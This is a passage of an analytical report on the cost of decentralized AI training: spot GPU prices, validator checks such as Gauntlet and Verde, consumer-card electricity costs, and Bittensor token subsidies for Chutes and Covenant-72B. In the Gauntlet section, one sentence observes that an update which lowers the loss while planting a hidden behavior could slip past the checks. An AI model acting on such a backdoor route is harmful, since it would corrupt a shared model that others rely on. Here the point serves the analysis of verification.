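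The spot discount is much less dependable in 2026. During the GPU shortage, SemiAnalysis found Amazon's interruptible B200s at $14 per GPU-hour, well above the $9.52 market price that EconoTimes reported in late November. At such prices, there is no discount to offset the cost of interruptions, so even one a month makes the spot machine a worse deal.

Renters can look for cheaper machines elsewhere, and *SkyNomad* (2026) is about using spot machines in several regions to lower the cost of AI jobs. But moving a job between regions adds traffic fees. A checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 700 gigabytes at 10 bytes per parameter. At an illustrative 5 cents per gigabyte, each move would cost $35, about as much as renting eight B200s for half an hour.

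Google also tested Decoupled DiLoCo by adding machines that were available only part of the time to four permanent learners. With up to 16 learners during the busy periods, training took 62 percent as long as with the permanent learners alone, compared with 80 percent for ordinary data parallelism. Adding only one learner made the data-parallel run 7 percent slower. All runs used the same total amount of computation, so the extra machines save money only if they are cheaper than the permanent ones.

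### How Gauntlet checks updates

Machines can return wrong results even when nobody is cheating. In the 32,000-GPU job at Meta, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days. Meta can test and remove its own hardware, but a project open to anyone cannot inspect its participants' machines. If such a project pays for contributions, some people will try to collect the money without doing the work.

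Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first tested Gauntlet, Covenant-72B's checking system, on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A program called a validator scores the updates (pseudo-gradients) in each round:

1. Participants train on text assigned to them and upload their updates within a short time window. The validator ignores anything that arrives outside it.
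2. The validator runs quick checks on many participants. It looks for missing or badly formatted files and compares a small sample of each participant's parameters with its own copy of the model. Failing these checks cuts part of the participant's score by a quarter.
3. It selects a few participants for a closer test. For each one, it measures the model's loss on random text, applies a scaled-down version of the update and measures the loss again. A useful update lowers the loss.
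4. It repeats the test on the text assigned to that participant. Someone who really trained on this text should improve the model more on it than on random text. Someone who copied another participant's update should show no such difference on average.
5. It combines the results into a score and selects the best participants' updates for merging.

The loss varies too much between rounds to compare directly, so Gauntlet ranks the participants tested in the same round and updates a long-term rating, much like those used in online games. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validators tested 5 participants per round, and updates from the top 15 went into the model. The software rescaled the updates before merging them so no participant could dominate by sending huge numbers.

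These tests measure whether an update is useful, not how the participant produced it. This lets participants earn a better score by processing extra text or tuning their settings, but it also makes abuse possible. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behavior may escape detection and that a harmful update can enter the model before its sender's score falls. An update that lowers the loss while also planting a hidden behavior could presumably pass.

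### What Gauntlet costs

Neither Lidin and colleagues nor *Covenant-72B* reports how much computation the validators used, but the amount is probably small. Measuring loss needs only the forward pass, which takes a third of the computation of training. Testing an update on two sets of text, before and after applying it, takes four measurements. If each set were a tenth as long as the text a participant trains on, testing 5 participants would add about 4 percent to the computation of 15 contributors. Each additional validator that repeated the tests would add the same amount.

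Unused updates may be much more expensive. Covenant-72B averaged 24.4 active participants per round but used updates from only 16.9 of them. If every participant did the same amount of work, together they performed 24.4 / 16.9, or 1.44 times, as much computation as went into the updates that were used.

This probably overestimates the waste, since some of the rejected participants may have copied updates or done very little. The surplus also lets an active participant immediately replace one that drops out. A project without a surplus would need some other kind of spare capacity.

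Even a rough estimate of *r* is impossible for the smaller run. Participants could choose how much text to process, and Lidin and colleagues put the total between 100 and 200 billion tokens. A model trained centrally on 120 billion tokens reached similar benchmark scores, so the open run may have needed anywhere from 17 percent less text to 67 percent more.

### Repeating the work

Volunteer science projects often send the same task to several machines and compare the answers. Doing everything twice makes *r* at least 2. If the two answers differ, finding the wrong one by majority vote takes a third machine. No one seems to have published a measurement of what full repetition costs in a large language-model run.

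A project could instead repeat only a random sample of the work. Checking 5 percent raises *r* to just 1.05, and a participant who fakes 50 rounds has a 92 percent chance of being caught at least once. This deters cheating only if participants who are caught lose more than they gained, for example because the project withholds earlier payments.

Comparing answers is hard in AI training because machines that do the work correctly can still get different results. Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, and the small differences build up over many training steps.

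Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *Verde*. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company developing ways to check machine learning done on other people's computers. Their software library, RepOps, makes different GPUs perform additions in the same order, so honest machines get exactly the same result. Two or more machines then perform the same training task, and the client accepts their results if they match.

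If the machines' results differ, a referee looks for where their calculations first diverged. Each machine sends short digital fingerprints of its checkpoints. The machines then repeat only the stretch between the last matching checkpoint and the first one that differs, saving checkpoints more often each time, until the referee narrows the dispute to a single training step. The referee compares the operations within that step in the same way and recalculates only one of them. This takes far less computing power than training the model, and it identifies the correct result as long as at least one machine is honest.

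To settle a dispute, the machines repeat less than 6 percent of the training with 20 checkpoints at each stage, and about 1 percent with 100. Most of the extra GPU time comes from doing the work at least twice and from using RepOps to fix the order of additions. When Arun and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, RepOps added 67 percent to the training time on an A100 and 374 percent on the older T4. Two machines doing the same work would therefore use about 3.3 times as much GPU time as an unchecked run on A100s, and 9.5 times as much on T4s.

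The overhead would probably be higher in a large run. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers, while large models usually train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which modern GPUs process much faster. It also works only on a single GPU, so it could not yet check a Covenant-72B participant, who needed at least eight.

Cryptographic proofs would avoid repeating the training on a second machine, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the task itself. For a model with 125 million parameters, proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes.

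### Estimates of the redundancy factor

On rented H100s, 10¹⁸ useful FLOP cost between $2.80 and $3.80 after the losses from communication and from replicas drifting apart. Checking participants multiplies this:

| Way of checking | GPU time per unit of accepted work | Cost of 10¹⁸ useful FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Admit only approved participants | about 1 | $2.80–3.80 |
| Gauntlet, with Covenant-72B's surplus | up to 1.44, plus validators | up to $4.00–5.50, plus validators |
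| Do everything twice | 2 | $5.60–7.60 |
| Verde with RepOps | 3.3 | $9.40–12.70 |
| Cryptographic proof | at least 10,000 | at least $28,000 |

The Verde row assumes that RepOps slows an H100 as much as it slows an A100. The row's value of 3.3 combines an *r* of 2 with this slowdown, though strictly speaking the slowdown lowers the utilization *m*.

The cheapest option is to know who the participants are, as INTELLECT-1's organizers did. Most of the cost of guarding against dishonest participants therefore comes from letting anyone join, which a project can avoid while still training over the internet.

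Small, independent replicas can recover part of the extra cost. The prices in the table assume that interruptions take up 10 percent of the time, as in Meta's synchronous Llama 3 run. At that run's failure rate, a server with eight GPUs would break down only about once every nine months. If the other servers carried on without it, a pooled run with reliable participants could avoid most of that 10 percent loss.

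## Consumer graphics cards and household electricity

Volunteer networks avoid a datacenter's largest expense, the hardware, because participants already own it. But home machines have slower chips and less memory than the rented datacenter GPUs compared so far, and their electricity is more expensive.

### Card prices in late 2026

Gensyn's *GPT@home* argues that consumer hardware often does more per dollar than datacenter cards. This was clearly true of Nvidia's fastest consumer card, the RTX 5090, at its list price of $1,999. A shortage of memory chips has since made it far more expensive. The hardware site TechSpot (2026) found that the cheapest one in stock in the United States cost $2,500 in November 2025 and $3,980 in July 2026. Around the start of September, TechSpot put the price at about $4,900. In Germany the card cost over €5,200, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe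 have blown past €5,000* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* reports a price of $8,500 on Amazon.

Prices of smaller cards then rose too. The RTX 5080 reached $2,000 in late October, twice its list price, according to *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026). Graphics card prices across the market rose 35 percent in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

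A complete computer can cost less than its graphics card sold separately. An HP desktop with an RTX 5090 was on sale for $4,390, reduced from $5,380 (Windows Central, 2026). The calculations below use $5,000 for a complete machine, which is probably a little low for the end of 2026.

### Speed, memory and energy

Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 as capable of 3,352 trillion operations per second. That figure applies to 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip half of them because they are zero. Training usually multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the results in 32 bits. The card peaks at about 210 trillion operations per second for this arithmetic, one sixteenth of the advertised speed.

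| | RTX 5080 | RTX 5090 | H100 | GB200, per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | 113 | 210 | 989 | 2,500 |
| Memory | 16 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB | 186 GB |
| Memory speed (TB per second) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Link to other GPUs (GB per second, both directions) | 128 | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Maximum power | 360 W | 575 W | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Joules per trillion FLOP at peak | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
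| Price | $2,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 | $47,000 |
| Price per trillion FLOP per second | $18 | $24 | $35 | $19 |

The technical figures are Nvidia's specifications. The RTX 5090 price covers a complete computer, while the RTX 5080 price covers only the card. The H100 and GB200 prices exclude the building. The H100 price is the hardware cost per chip in xAI's Colossus, and the GB200 price is Bernstein's estimate for a rack, divided by the rack's 72 GPUs.

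At late-2026 prices, an RTX 5090 computer costs more per unit of speed than a GB200 rack. Smaller cards are better value. In July the 16-gigabyte RTX 5070 Ti cost $960, or about $11 per trillion FLOP per second, but its small memory limits the size of the model it can train.

Energy use is a bigger disadvantage. Per FLOP, the RTX 5090 uses almost four times as much energy as an H100 and almost six times as much as a GB200. The slow link between cards matters less, because home computers usually contain only one card. Home internet connections are thousands of times slower than that link.

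### Electricity per useful FLOP

If a machine draws *W* kilowatts and electricity costs *e* dollars per kilowatt-hour, then

**electricity cost of 10¹⁸ useful FLOP = *W* × *e* × 10¹⁸ / (3600 × *F* × *m* × *s*)**

An RTX 5090 draws 575 watts at full load. If the rest of the computer draws 100 watts and the power supply loses 10 percent of its input, the machine draws 0.75 kilowatts from the wall. At 40 percent utilization and with *s* at 1, it performs 10¹⁸ useful FLOP in 3.3 hours and uses about 2.5 kilowatt-hours.

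A GB200 needs only about 0.47 kilowatt-hours, including its share of the servers, switches and cooling. This figure assumes about 2.1 kilowatts of computing equipment per GPU and takes the average load and cooling overhead from Epoch AI's cost model. The comparison is slightly unfair to the home machine because it assumes that machine runs at full power. At the datacenter's average load of 71 percent, the home machine would still use almost four times as much energy as the GB200.

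Households also pay more per kilowatt-hour. The following prices are round figures close to the 2025 averages, except for the American industrial price, which comes from Epoch AI. The exchange rate used is $1.15 per euro.

| | Household price per kWh | Industrial price per kWh | RTX 5090 at home, per 10¹⁸ useful FLOP | GB200 in a datacenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 cents | 8.3 cents | $0.42 | $0.04 |
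| Germany | 44 cents (38 euro cents) | 21 cents (18 euro cents) | $1.09 | $0.10 |

In both countries, the electricity for each useful FLOP costs about 11 times as much at home as in a hyperscale cluster. Consumer graphics cards use about five times as much electricity for the same work, and household power is about twice the price.

Owners can narrow this gap somewhat by limiting their cards' power. Graphics cards are least efficient near maximum power, so a lower limit usually reduces power use by a larger percentage than speed. If cutting a card's power by a third slowed it by a tenth, the machine would use about 20 percent less electricity for the same work. Utilization could also exceed 40 percent, because an RTX 5090 has more than twice as much memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed as an H100 and spends less time waiting for its own memory.

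### Full cost and marginal cost

To calculate the full cost, suppose the owner charges 24 percent of the machine's price per year, the rate in Epoch AI's model for datacenter hardware. For a $5,000 computer, that is $1,200 a year, or 14 cents an hour if it runs constantly. If it trains for only eight hours a day and does nothing else, the charge is 41 cents per hour of training.

For an idle machine bought for gaming, the only costs that count are electricity and wear. Wear is hard to measure, so the table uses an illustrative 2 cents an hour, or $175 for a year of continuous training. The German machine costs €5,200.

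| Cost of 10¹⁸ useful FLOP | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, electricity and wear only | $0.49 | $1.16 |
| RTX 5090, full cost, always running | $0.88 | $1.64 |
| RTX 5090, full cost, eight hours a day | $1.78 | $2.72 |
| H100, rented in one datacenter | $2.14 | – |
| GB200, owned in a hyperscale cluster | $0.62 | – |

Before any penalty for distribution, computation on an idle consumer card in the United States costs less than a quarter as much as on rented H100s and about 20 percent less than on an owned GB200 cluster. The idle-hardware argument is therefore correct for raw computation, at least where electricity is cheap. In Germany, computation on an idle card still costs less than on H100s rented at the American price, but almost twice as much as on the GB200 cluster.

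Buying cards to train on them is less attractive, because at $0.88 the home machine costs about 40 percent more than the GB200, even if it runs continuously. If the card still sold at its list price, a complete computer would cost about $3,000 and the figure would fall to $0.70.

The home machine loses its advantage once the combined penalty exceeds the following factors:

| Compared with | Idle card in the United States | Idle card in Germany |
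|---|---|---|
| Rented H100s, late 2026 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Rented H100s at the October 2025 contract price | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Owned GB200 cluster | 1.3 | already more expensive |

These limits depend heavily on GPU rental prices. Much of consumer cards' cost advantage over rented H100s comes from the rise in rents during 2026, and it would shrink again if rents fell.

### How the penalties use up the lead

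Suppose 16 volunteers with RTX 5090s each train a full replica of a model. At 10 bytes per parameter, each card's 32 gigabytes of memory can hold about 3 billion parameters. With Covenant-72B's compression, each machine uploads 82 megabytes per round, which takes 11 seconds at 60 megabits per second. Downloading the other 15 machines' uploads takes another 33 seconds at 300 megabits per second. If the machines compute for ten minutes between exchanges, they spend 93 percent of the time computing.

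If a home machine draws 0.15 kilowatts while it waits, those 44 seconds add only about 2 percent to the cost of electricity and wear. The other losses occur while the card runs at full power. The replica penalty below, 1.23 to 1.7, comes from the 15-billion-parameter DiLoCo experiment and may be too low for a model of this size.

| Losses included | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.49 | $1.16 |
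| Waiting for the network | $0.50 | $1.18 |
| 16 replicas | $0.61–0.85 | $1.46–2.01 |
| A model half the most efficient size | $0.74–1.02 | $1.75–2.41 |
| Unused updates, as in Covenant-72B | $1.06–1.46 | $2.52–3.48 |

The replica penalty alone cancels most or all of the American card's cost advantage over the GB200 cluster, but the card remains cheaper than rented H100s after every step in the table. In Germany, the card's advantage over rented H100s is doubtful once memory limits the model, and unused updates eliminate it.

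For small models, idle American gaming cards can therefore be cheaper than renting, but the scale is modest. Sixteen RTX 5090s perform about as much arithmetic as three or four H100s, and it takes 38 to match one eight-H100 server. A group that rents the server also avoids the replica penalty and doesn't have to recruit anyone.

The remaining cost advantage of consumer cards disappears quickly as models get larger. A replica a quarter of the most efficient size needs 3.6 times as much computation to reach the same quality. Together with the lower replica penalty of 1.23, this raises the American cost to $2.21, slightly more than that of rented H100s. A 3-billion-parameter model reaches this point when it has to match an efficient 12-billion-parameter model, which a cluster can train with about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of what INTELLECT-1 used.

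To train a model too large for their graphics cards, volunteers have to find more memory or split the model. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay published by Pluralis Research, points out that some consumer devices have plenty of memory. Apple's M3 Max supports 128 gigabytes, more than an H100, though it reads from that memory only about an eighth as fast. Software can also move parts of the model between a graphics card and the computer's ordinary memory. But ordinary memory has become expensive too. TechSpot reports that prices more than quadrupled in eight months.

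Splitting the model puts more strain on the network. Long cites a 1.3-billion-parameter model that took about twice as long to train over connections of 200 megabits per second. Gensyn describes an experiment across three continents in which training took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as in a datacenter. At full cost, a factor of 3.5 would eliminate any cost advantage shown in the tables. The loss is smaller for idle machines, because they use less power while they wait.

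Slow cards are also better suited to slow connections than fast cards are. Even with compression, the home connection in the earlier 8-billion-parameter example limited an H100 to 28 percent of its peak. On the same connection, an RTX 5090 could reach the full 40 percent of its peak because it needs far less data per second.

### Cooling, cheap power and low utilization

Long gives three reasons why decentralized training might compete on price, one being that scattered machines need no datacenter cooling, which the essay puts at about 40 percent of a datacenter's operating expense. In Epoch AI's more recent model, cooling and electrical losses together account for 12 percent of the electricity bill, or less than 1 percent of the full cost. Even at 40 percent of the electricity bill, they would be only about 3 percent of the full cost. Cooling equipment adds to this, but the entire building,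 including all its power and cooling equipment, makes up about 19 percent of the full cost.

A computer that draws 750 watts warms a room like a small electric heater. In summer, an air conditioner that removes three units of heat per unit of electricity would need another 250 watts to remove that heat. This is an overhead of 33 percent, compared with 14 percent in the datacenter.

In winter, if the room has an ordinary electric heater, the computer's heat replaces the heater's watt for watt. The only cost of training is then wear, about 7 cents per 10¹⁸ useful FLOP, which is the lowest cost in the comparison. If the room has a heat pump, the computer's heat offsets only about a third of its electricity use, because the pump would have produced the same heat with less electricity.

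Long also argues that small machines can use cheap power that a large datacenter cannot, such as landfill gas or surplus renewable energy. Electricity makes up almost half of the full cost of an RTX 5090, so cheap power matters much more here than in a hyperscale cluster. With free electricity around the clock, the home machine's full cost would fall to $0.45, below the GB200's $0.62. But surplus power is available only at certain times, and if the machine could run only eight hours a day, its full cost would be $1.36. Somebody who sets up computers next to a landfill is also no longer using idle hardware, and might do better to install more efficient chips.

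Low utilization adds little to the marginal cost of training on machines that people already own for other uses. A machine that waits half the time does half as much work per day but uses only about 20 percent more electricity per unit of work. Low utilization does matter at full cost, because the card's purchase price is spread over less work. It also delays the finished model.

### Laptops and phones

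*Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for phones and laptops, emphasizing carbon emissions. Smartphones are idle at least 75 percent of the time, and over 80 percent of their carbon footprint comes from manufacturing and other sources unrelated to their use, so those emissions occur whether or not the phone also trains a model.

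Xue and colleagues measured the energy three devices used to train a model with 125 million parameters for 100 steps. Each step used 16 passages of 512 tokens, so the training took about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Dividing each device's measured energy by this number gives its energy per FLOP, which can be compared with that of the devices above.

| Device | Time | Energy in the test | Energy per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
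|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (Snapdragon 888) | 3,510 s | 9.75 Wh | 15.9 kWh |
| Laptop (Apple M2 Pro) | 480 s | 2 Wh | 3.3 kWh |
| Nvidia A5000 | 250 s | 15.28 Wh | 24.9 kWh |
| RTX 5090, calculated | – | – | 2.5 kWh |
| GB200, calculated | – | – | 0.47 kWh |

The laptop used less than a seventh of the A5000's energy, but the A5000 is a poor proxy for datacenter hardware. It is a workstation card, and this speed was only about 2 percent of its peak, probably because the model and batch were too small to use more of its capacity. A GB200 at normal utilization would use about a seventh of the laptop's energy and less than a thirtieth of the phone's. In a second test, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, four laptops and 15 phones also used less energy than one A5000, but the results per FLOP hardly changed.

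Xue and colleagues calculate that 15 laptops or 69 phones, each training for eight hours a day, could replace an H100, cutting carbon emissions by a factor of four with laptops or eight with phones. Elsewhere they put the H100's speed at 267 trillion FLOP per second, while Nvidia's figure for the 16-bit arithmetic used in training is 989 trillion. If the carbon estimate uses the lower number, replacing an H100 would take 3.7 times as many devices. The reduction would then shrink to a factor of about two for phones and almost disappear for laptops. Phones and laptops also slow down when sustained training heats them up.

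### How much idle hardware is available

Long considers the price of training less important than the amount of computing power a network can gather. The largest precedent is Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers. It peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second early in the Covid-19 pandemic, with about 2 million devices. (Long gives half that speed, probably because Folding@home published two counts, one of them converted to equivalent operations on ordinary processors.)

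Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at Folding@home's peak speed would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the training of GPT-4. The comparison assumes that every operation is as useful as one in a cluster, but Folding@home's volunteers could work on separate simulations without exchanging results. The peak is also small by late-2026 standards. About 2,400 GB200s, or 34 racks, match it at 40 percent utilization and need around 5 megawatts.

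Newer devices could do much more. Two million RTX 5080s would match the combined peak speed of 90,000 GB200s. Phones would add less than their number suggests. Xue and colleagues count over 6.5 billion smartphones. If all of them trained for eight hours a day at the speed measured in the test, they would average 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimated that a single frontier datacenter could deliver about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers at the end of 2025.

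A growing network also has to accept more expensive hours. People whose computers are heating a cold room, or running on solar power they could otherwise sell only cheaply, lose almost nothing by joining. But few people are in this position, and only for part of the year or day. The next participants have to pay normal household prices or use older hardware:

| Machine and electricity | Electricity cost of 10¹⁸ FLOP |
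|---|---|
| RTX 5090 replacing an electric heater | $0 |
| RTX 5090 on solar power worth 8 cents per kWh | $0.20 |
| RTX 5090, American household | $0.42 |
| M2 Pro laptop, American household | $0.55 |
| RTX 3090 (2020), American household | $0.83 |
| RTX 5090, German household | $1.09 |
| RTX 3090, German household | $2.15 |
| Snapdragon 888 phone, American household | $2.70 |

These figures exclude hardware wear and any penalty from distributing the training. The RTX 3090 rows assume 40 percent utilization, and the laptop and phone rows use measured energy.

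The time a card is available is also limited. It may be idle overnight, but a project that needs it around the clock competes with its owner's use. A year of continuous training on an RTX 5090 uses about 6,600 kilowatt-hours, roughly two-thirds of an average American household's annual electricity use. That electricity would cost about $1,100 in the United States and $2,900 in Germany. Gensyn notes that volunteers in such projects bear all of these costs, which limits how large the projects can become.

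Once the idle cards are all in use, the network can grow only if people buy new ones. Each additional 10¹⁸ useful FLOP then costs at least $0.88 in the United States instead of $0.49. Even before the losses from distribution, $0.88 is more than a hyperscale owner pays.

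## Token rewards and who pays for the compute

Few people will buy hardware or rent datacenter GPUs for a shared training run unless they are paid. A network without customers or investors can pay contributors in a cryptocurrency it issues. Bittensor, the network behind Covenant-72B, works this way.

### How Bittensor pays participants

Bittensor's *Emissions*, part of the network's documentation, describes the process:

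1. Every 12 seconds, the software adds a block of transactions to a public ledger and creates half a TAO, the network's main currency. This makes about 3,600 TAO a day. As Fortune (2025) reported, the rate fell by half for the first time in December 2025, as planned from the start. The total can never exceed 21 million.
2. The software divides the new TAO among the subnets, separate projects that each have their own token. Since June 2026, a subnet gets a larger share if its token has a higher average market price.
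3. Each subnet's TAO goes into a pool, an automatic exchange where people trade TAO for the subnet's token and back.
4. The software also creates up to 7,200 new subnet tokens a day for the people involved in each subnet. Miners, who do the computing, get 41 percent. Validators, who score the miners' work, share another 41 percent with the investors who back them. The subnet's owner gets 18 percent.
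5. Miners who have to pay rent or electricity bills sell their subnet tokens for TAO in the pool, and then sell the TAO for dollars.

Other holders bear the cost in the last step. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, so a token is worth 0.1 TAO. In the simplest kind of pool, a trade leaves the product of the two amounts unchanged. If a miner sells 1,000 tokens, the pool has 11,000 tokens and about 909 TAO. The miner receives about 91 TAO, and the price falls by 17 percent to 0.083 TAO. Other holders bear this loss unless new buyers push the price back up.

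New TAO also dilutes existing holdings. *Bittensor and TAO* (sawinyh, 2026) gives a circulating supply of roughly 10.85 million TAO in April 2026. At 3,600 a day, the network creates 1.3 million TAO a year, or 12 percent of that supply. Someone who owned 1 percent of all TAO and earned no rewards would own 0.89 percent a year later. Investors who back a validator offset some of this dilution with their share of the rewards, so it most affects people who simply hold the currency.

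### What Chutes' users pay and what it costs

The best evidence on the size of the subsidy comes from Chutes, a Bittensor subnet that runs open AI models for customers. It doesn't train models, but it has paying users and competitors with published prices.

Pine Analytics' *Peeling back the layers of Bittensor's valuation* (2026) estimates that Chutes received 14.4 percent of all new TAO in March 2026. That was about 518 TAO a day, or $52 million a year at the price at the time. Its customers paid $1.3 million to $2.4 million a year, so the subsidy was 22 to 40 times the revenue.

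Chutes processed about 101 billion text tokens a day, so the new TAO came to $1.41 per million. Together.ai, a conventional provider, charged $0.88 per million for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and DeepSeek V3 cost $0.40 to $0.80. Pine Analytics concludes that Chutes would be 1.6 to 3.5 times as expensive as centralized services without the subsidy.

By the same figures, customers paid an average of about 4 to 7 cents per million text tokens. Chutes' list prices were mostly higher, such as 27 cents per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V3.1, according to Own Your Mind's *Chutes* (2026). But Chutes also had a free tier for about a year, and its subscriptions allowed very heavy use. When it ended the free tier in February 2026, it explained that heavy users were consuming 56 to 324 times what they paid for, measured at its pay-as-you-go prices.

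Pine Analytics' figures show that Chutes' users paid a small part of the cost, but not that Chutes used its hardware less efficiently than its competitors. The calculation counts all the new TAO as the cost of running the service, although that TAO goes into the pool and miners get only 41 percent of the subnet tokens. If the miners' costs equaled 41 percent of the $52 million, running the service would cost $0.58 per million text tokens, or about 0.7 to 1.4 times what its competitors charge.

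The amount of text Chutes processes is also uncertain. Chutes has claimed 160 billion text tokens a day. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers and publishes its traffic, showed only 6.8 billion for Chutes in spring 2026. Chutes has other customers too, so the true total could be far higher. But if it was well below 101 billion, each million text tokens cost more than these estimates suggest.

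The subsidy seems to have shrunk since March. In August 2026, the cryptocurrency tracker DefiLlama listed the Chutes token at $10.83. At that price, 7,200 new tokens a day are worth about $28 million a year, of which miners get up to $12 million. In June, DefiLlama counted $481,708 in fees over 30 days for all the Bittensor projects it tracked, including Chutes, a rate of just under $6 million a year. Miners' rewards at Chutes may therefore have been only about twice its revenue, or somewhat more.

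Chutes' supporters had reported this level of revenue much earlier. TAO Daily's *From $0 to $6M, Chutes Achieves Explosive Revenue Growth* put it at about $6 million a year by October 2025. DefiLlama counted only $3.69 million in total fees by August 2026. Ten months at the claimed rate would have produced about $5 million, so either the claim was too high, revenue fell afterwards, or DefiLlama's count is incomplete.

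The next TAO halving comes when 15.75 million TAO exist. At 3,600 a day, that takes four years from the first halving, until about December 2029. Pine Analytics expected it sooner, in late 2026 or 2027, and thought it would force Chutes to raise prices or lose miners. But a TAO halving does not directly reduce the number of subnet tokens that miners receive. Subnet tokens have their own halvings, which could begin in 2027 for the oldest subnets.

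### How much of the subsidy buys computation

Bittensor's total yearly issuance was worth about $360 million in March 2026, but this overstates what the network spends on computing. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) reports that 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 percent of miners' rewards on April 16, while only 20 were destroying none. Gaspar is a strategist at the cryptocurrency firm FalconX and owns SubnetStats, which supplied some of the data. He discloses that he will benefit if the report increases interest in Bittensor, but that is little reason to doubt a finding that is unflattering to the network.

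From November 2025 to June 2026, subnets had a motive to destroy their miners' rewards. A subnet received more TAO if investors put more into it than they took out, and miners who sold their rewards took TAO out. Under the rule that replaced this one, a subnet that withholds half of its miners' rewards loses half its weight in the division of new TAO.

Miners' rewards are a poor measure of the work they do. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an empirical study of the network, found that rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with the number of tokens miners had staked (locked up as a deposit), but only 0.1 to 0.3 with their performance.

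Gaspar also gives Bittensor's revenue as $17 million a year. This comes from subnet registration and transaction fees, paid mostly by people who run projects or trade tokens, so it does not show that customers are paying for AI services. Pine Analytics could verify only $3 million to $15 million a year in customer revenue across the network. Most of the upper figure comes from an unaudited projection of $10.4 million for Targon, a subnet that sells GPU computing to businesses. According to sawinyh, Targon received about $18 million a year in new tokens, 1.7 times its projected revenue, so the subsidy varies greatly between subnets.

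### What Covenant-72B cost

For training, the subsidy can be compared with the value of the GPU time. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A B200 peaks at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit precision, so a good cluster running at 40 percent utilization would have needed about 147,000 GPU-hours.

The participants used much more. In each round, a participant ran eight GPUs for about 21 minutes, including communication, and processed 11.8 million text tokens. Processing all 1.1 trillion tokens took about 93,000 such contributions, or 263,000 GPU-hours. The total rises to 380,000 GPU-hours with active participants whose updates did not enter the model, assuming every participant did the same amount of work.

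Time between rounds may have added a lot more. At the average number of contributors, the run needed about 5,500 rounds, which take 81 days without a break. But *Checkpoint-One*, from Covenant AI, the company that organized the run, gives September 12, 2025, as the start date, and TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* had reported the end of pre-training by February 9, 2026, so the run lasted at most 150 days. Covenant AI mentions that validators ran out of memory and participants fell out of step. If participants kept their machines for all 150 days, they paid for about 700,000 GPU-hours, and the machines spent only about half of that time in computing windows, compared with the 94.5 percent reported for each round.

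B200s rented for $9.52 an hour in late November 2026, but for much less during the run. An H100 cost $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract in October 2025, and $2.80 on average in November. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, so if rent was proportional to speed, it cost between $3.90 and $6.40 an hour.

| GPU time counted | GPU-hours | At estimated 2025 rents | At $9.52 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
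| B200 cluster at 40% utilization | 147,000 | $0.6–0.9 million | $1.4 million |
| Participants whose updates entered the model | 263,000 | $1.0–1.7 million | $2.5 million |
| All active participants | 380,000 | $1.5–2.4 million | $3.6 million |
| All active participants, for 150 days | 700,000 | $2.7–4.5 million | $6.7 million |

The third row is probably the best estimate of what the run cost. If most participants could not return their machines during interruptions, the fourth row is probably better. At late-2026 prices, the same computation would cost about $300,000 on an owned GB200 cluster and $1.0 million on rented H100s in one datacenter.

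### What the participants received

Templar, the subnet that trained Covenant-72B, destroyed half of its miners' rewards during the run, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*. The miners therefore received at most 1,476 subnet tokens a day, or about 221,000 over 150 days.

Two TokenRadar pages list the subnet token at $7.51 in mid-December 2025 and $5.19 in mid-February 2026. The price changes on those pages imply about $8.50 in mid-November and $9.00 in mid-January. At these prices, the miners' tokens were worth $1.1 million to $2.0 million in total.

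The rewards were therefore similar to the estimated cost of the active participants' computing time, $1.5 to 2.4 million. Miners who rented B200s at market prices and sold their tokens immediately probably made little money or lost some. Those who held them could have done much better, because the total value of Templar's tokens rose from $21 million in mid-February to $98 million in late March. But the price fell sharply in April, when Covenant AI left Bittensor.

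Miners received about a quarter of the tokens that Templar paid out. The validators, their backers and the subnet's owner together got tokens worth $3.3 to 5.7 million, which brings the total to between $4.5 and 7.7 million. Some of their share paid for checking updates and developing the software, and some moved wealth from one group of token holders to another, so much of it was not a cost of training.

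Participants could not have sold all these tokens at the quoted prices. On December 14, daily payouts were worth about $43,000, while daily trading in the token totaled only $48,000. If everyone had sold immediately, the price would almost certainly have fallen, so these dollar amounts are closer to an upper limit than to what participants earned.

A network that pays in tokens can stop paying between runs. After its training run ended, Templar held a competition to make its software faster and destroyed 95 to 100 percent of miners' rewards, so it no longer paid for machines it did not need. The owner of a cluster has to keep paying for the hardware, but can use it for other work or rent it out.

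### Why a subsidy can't make rented GPUs cheaper

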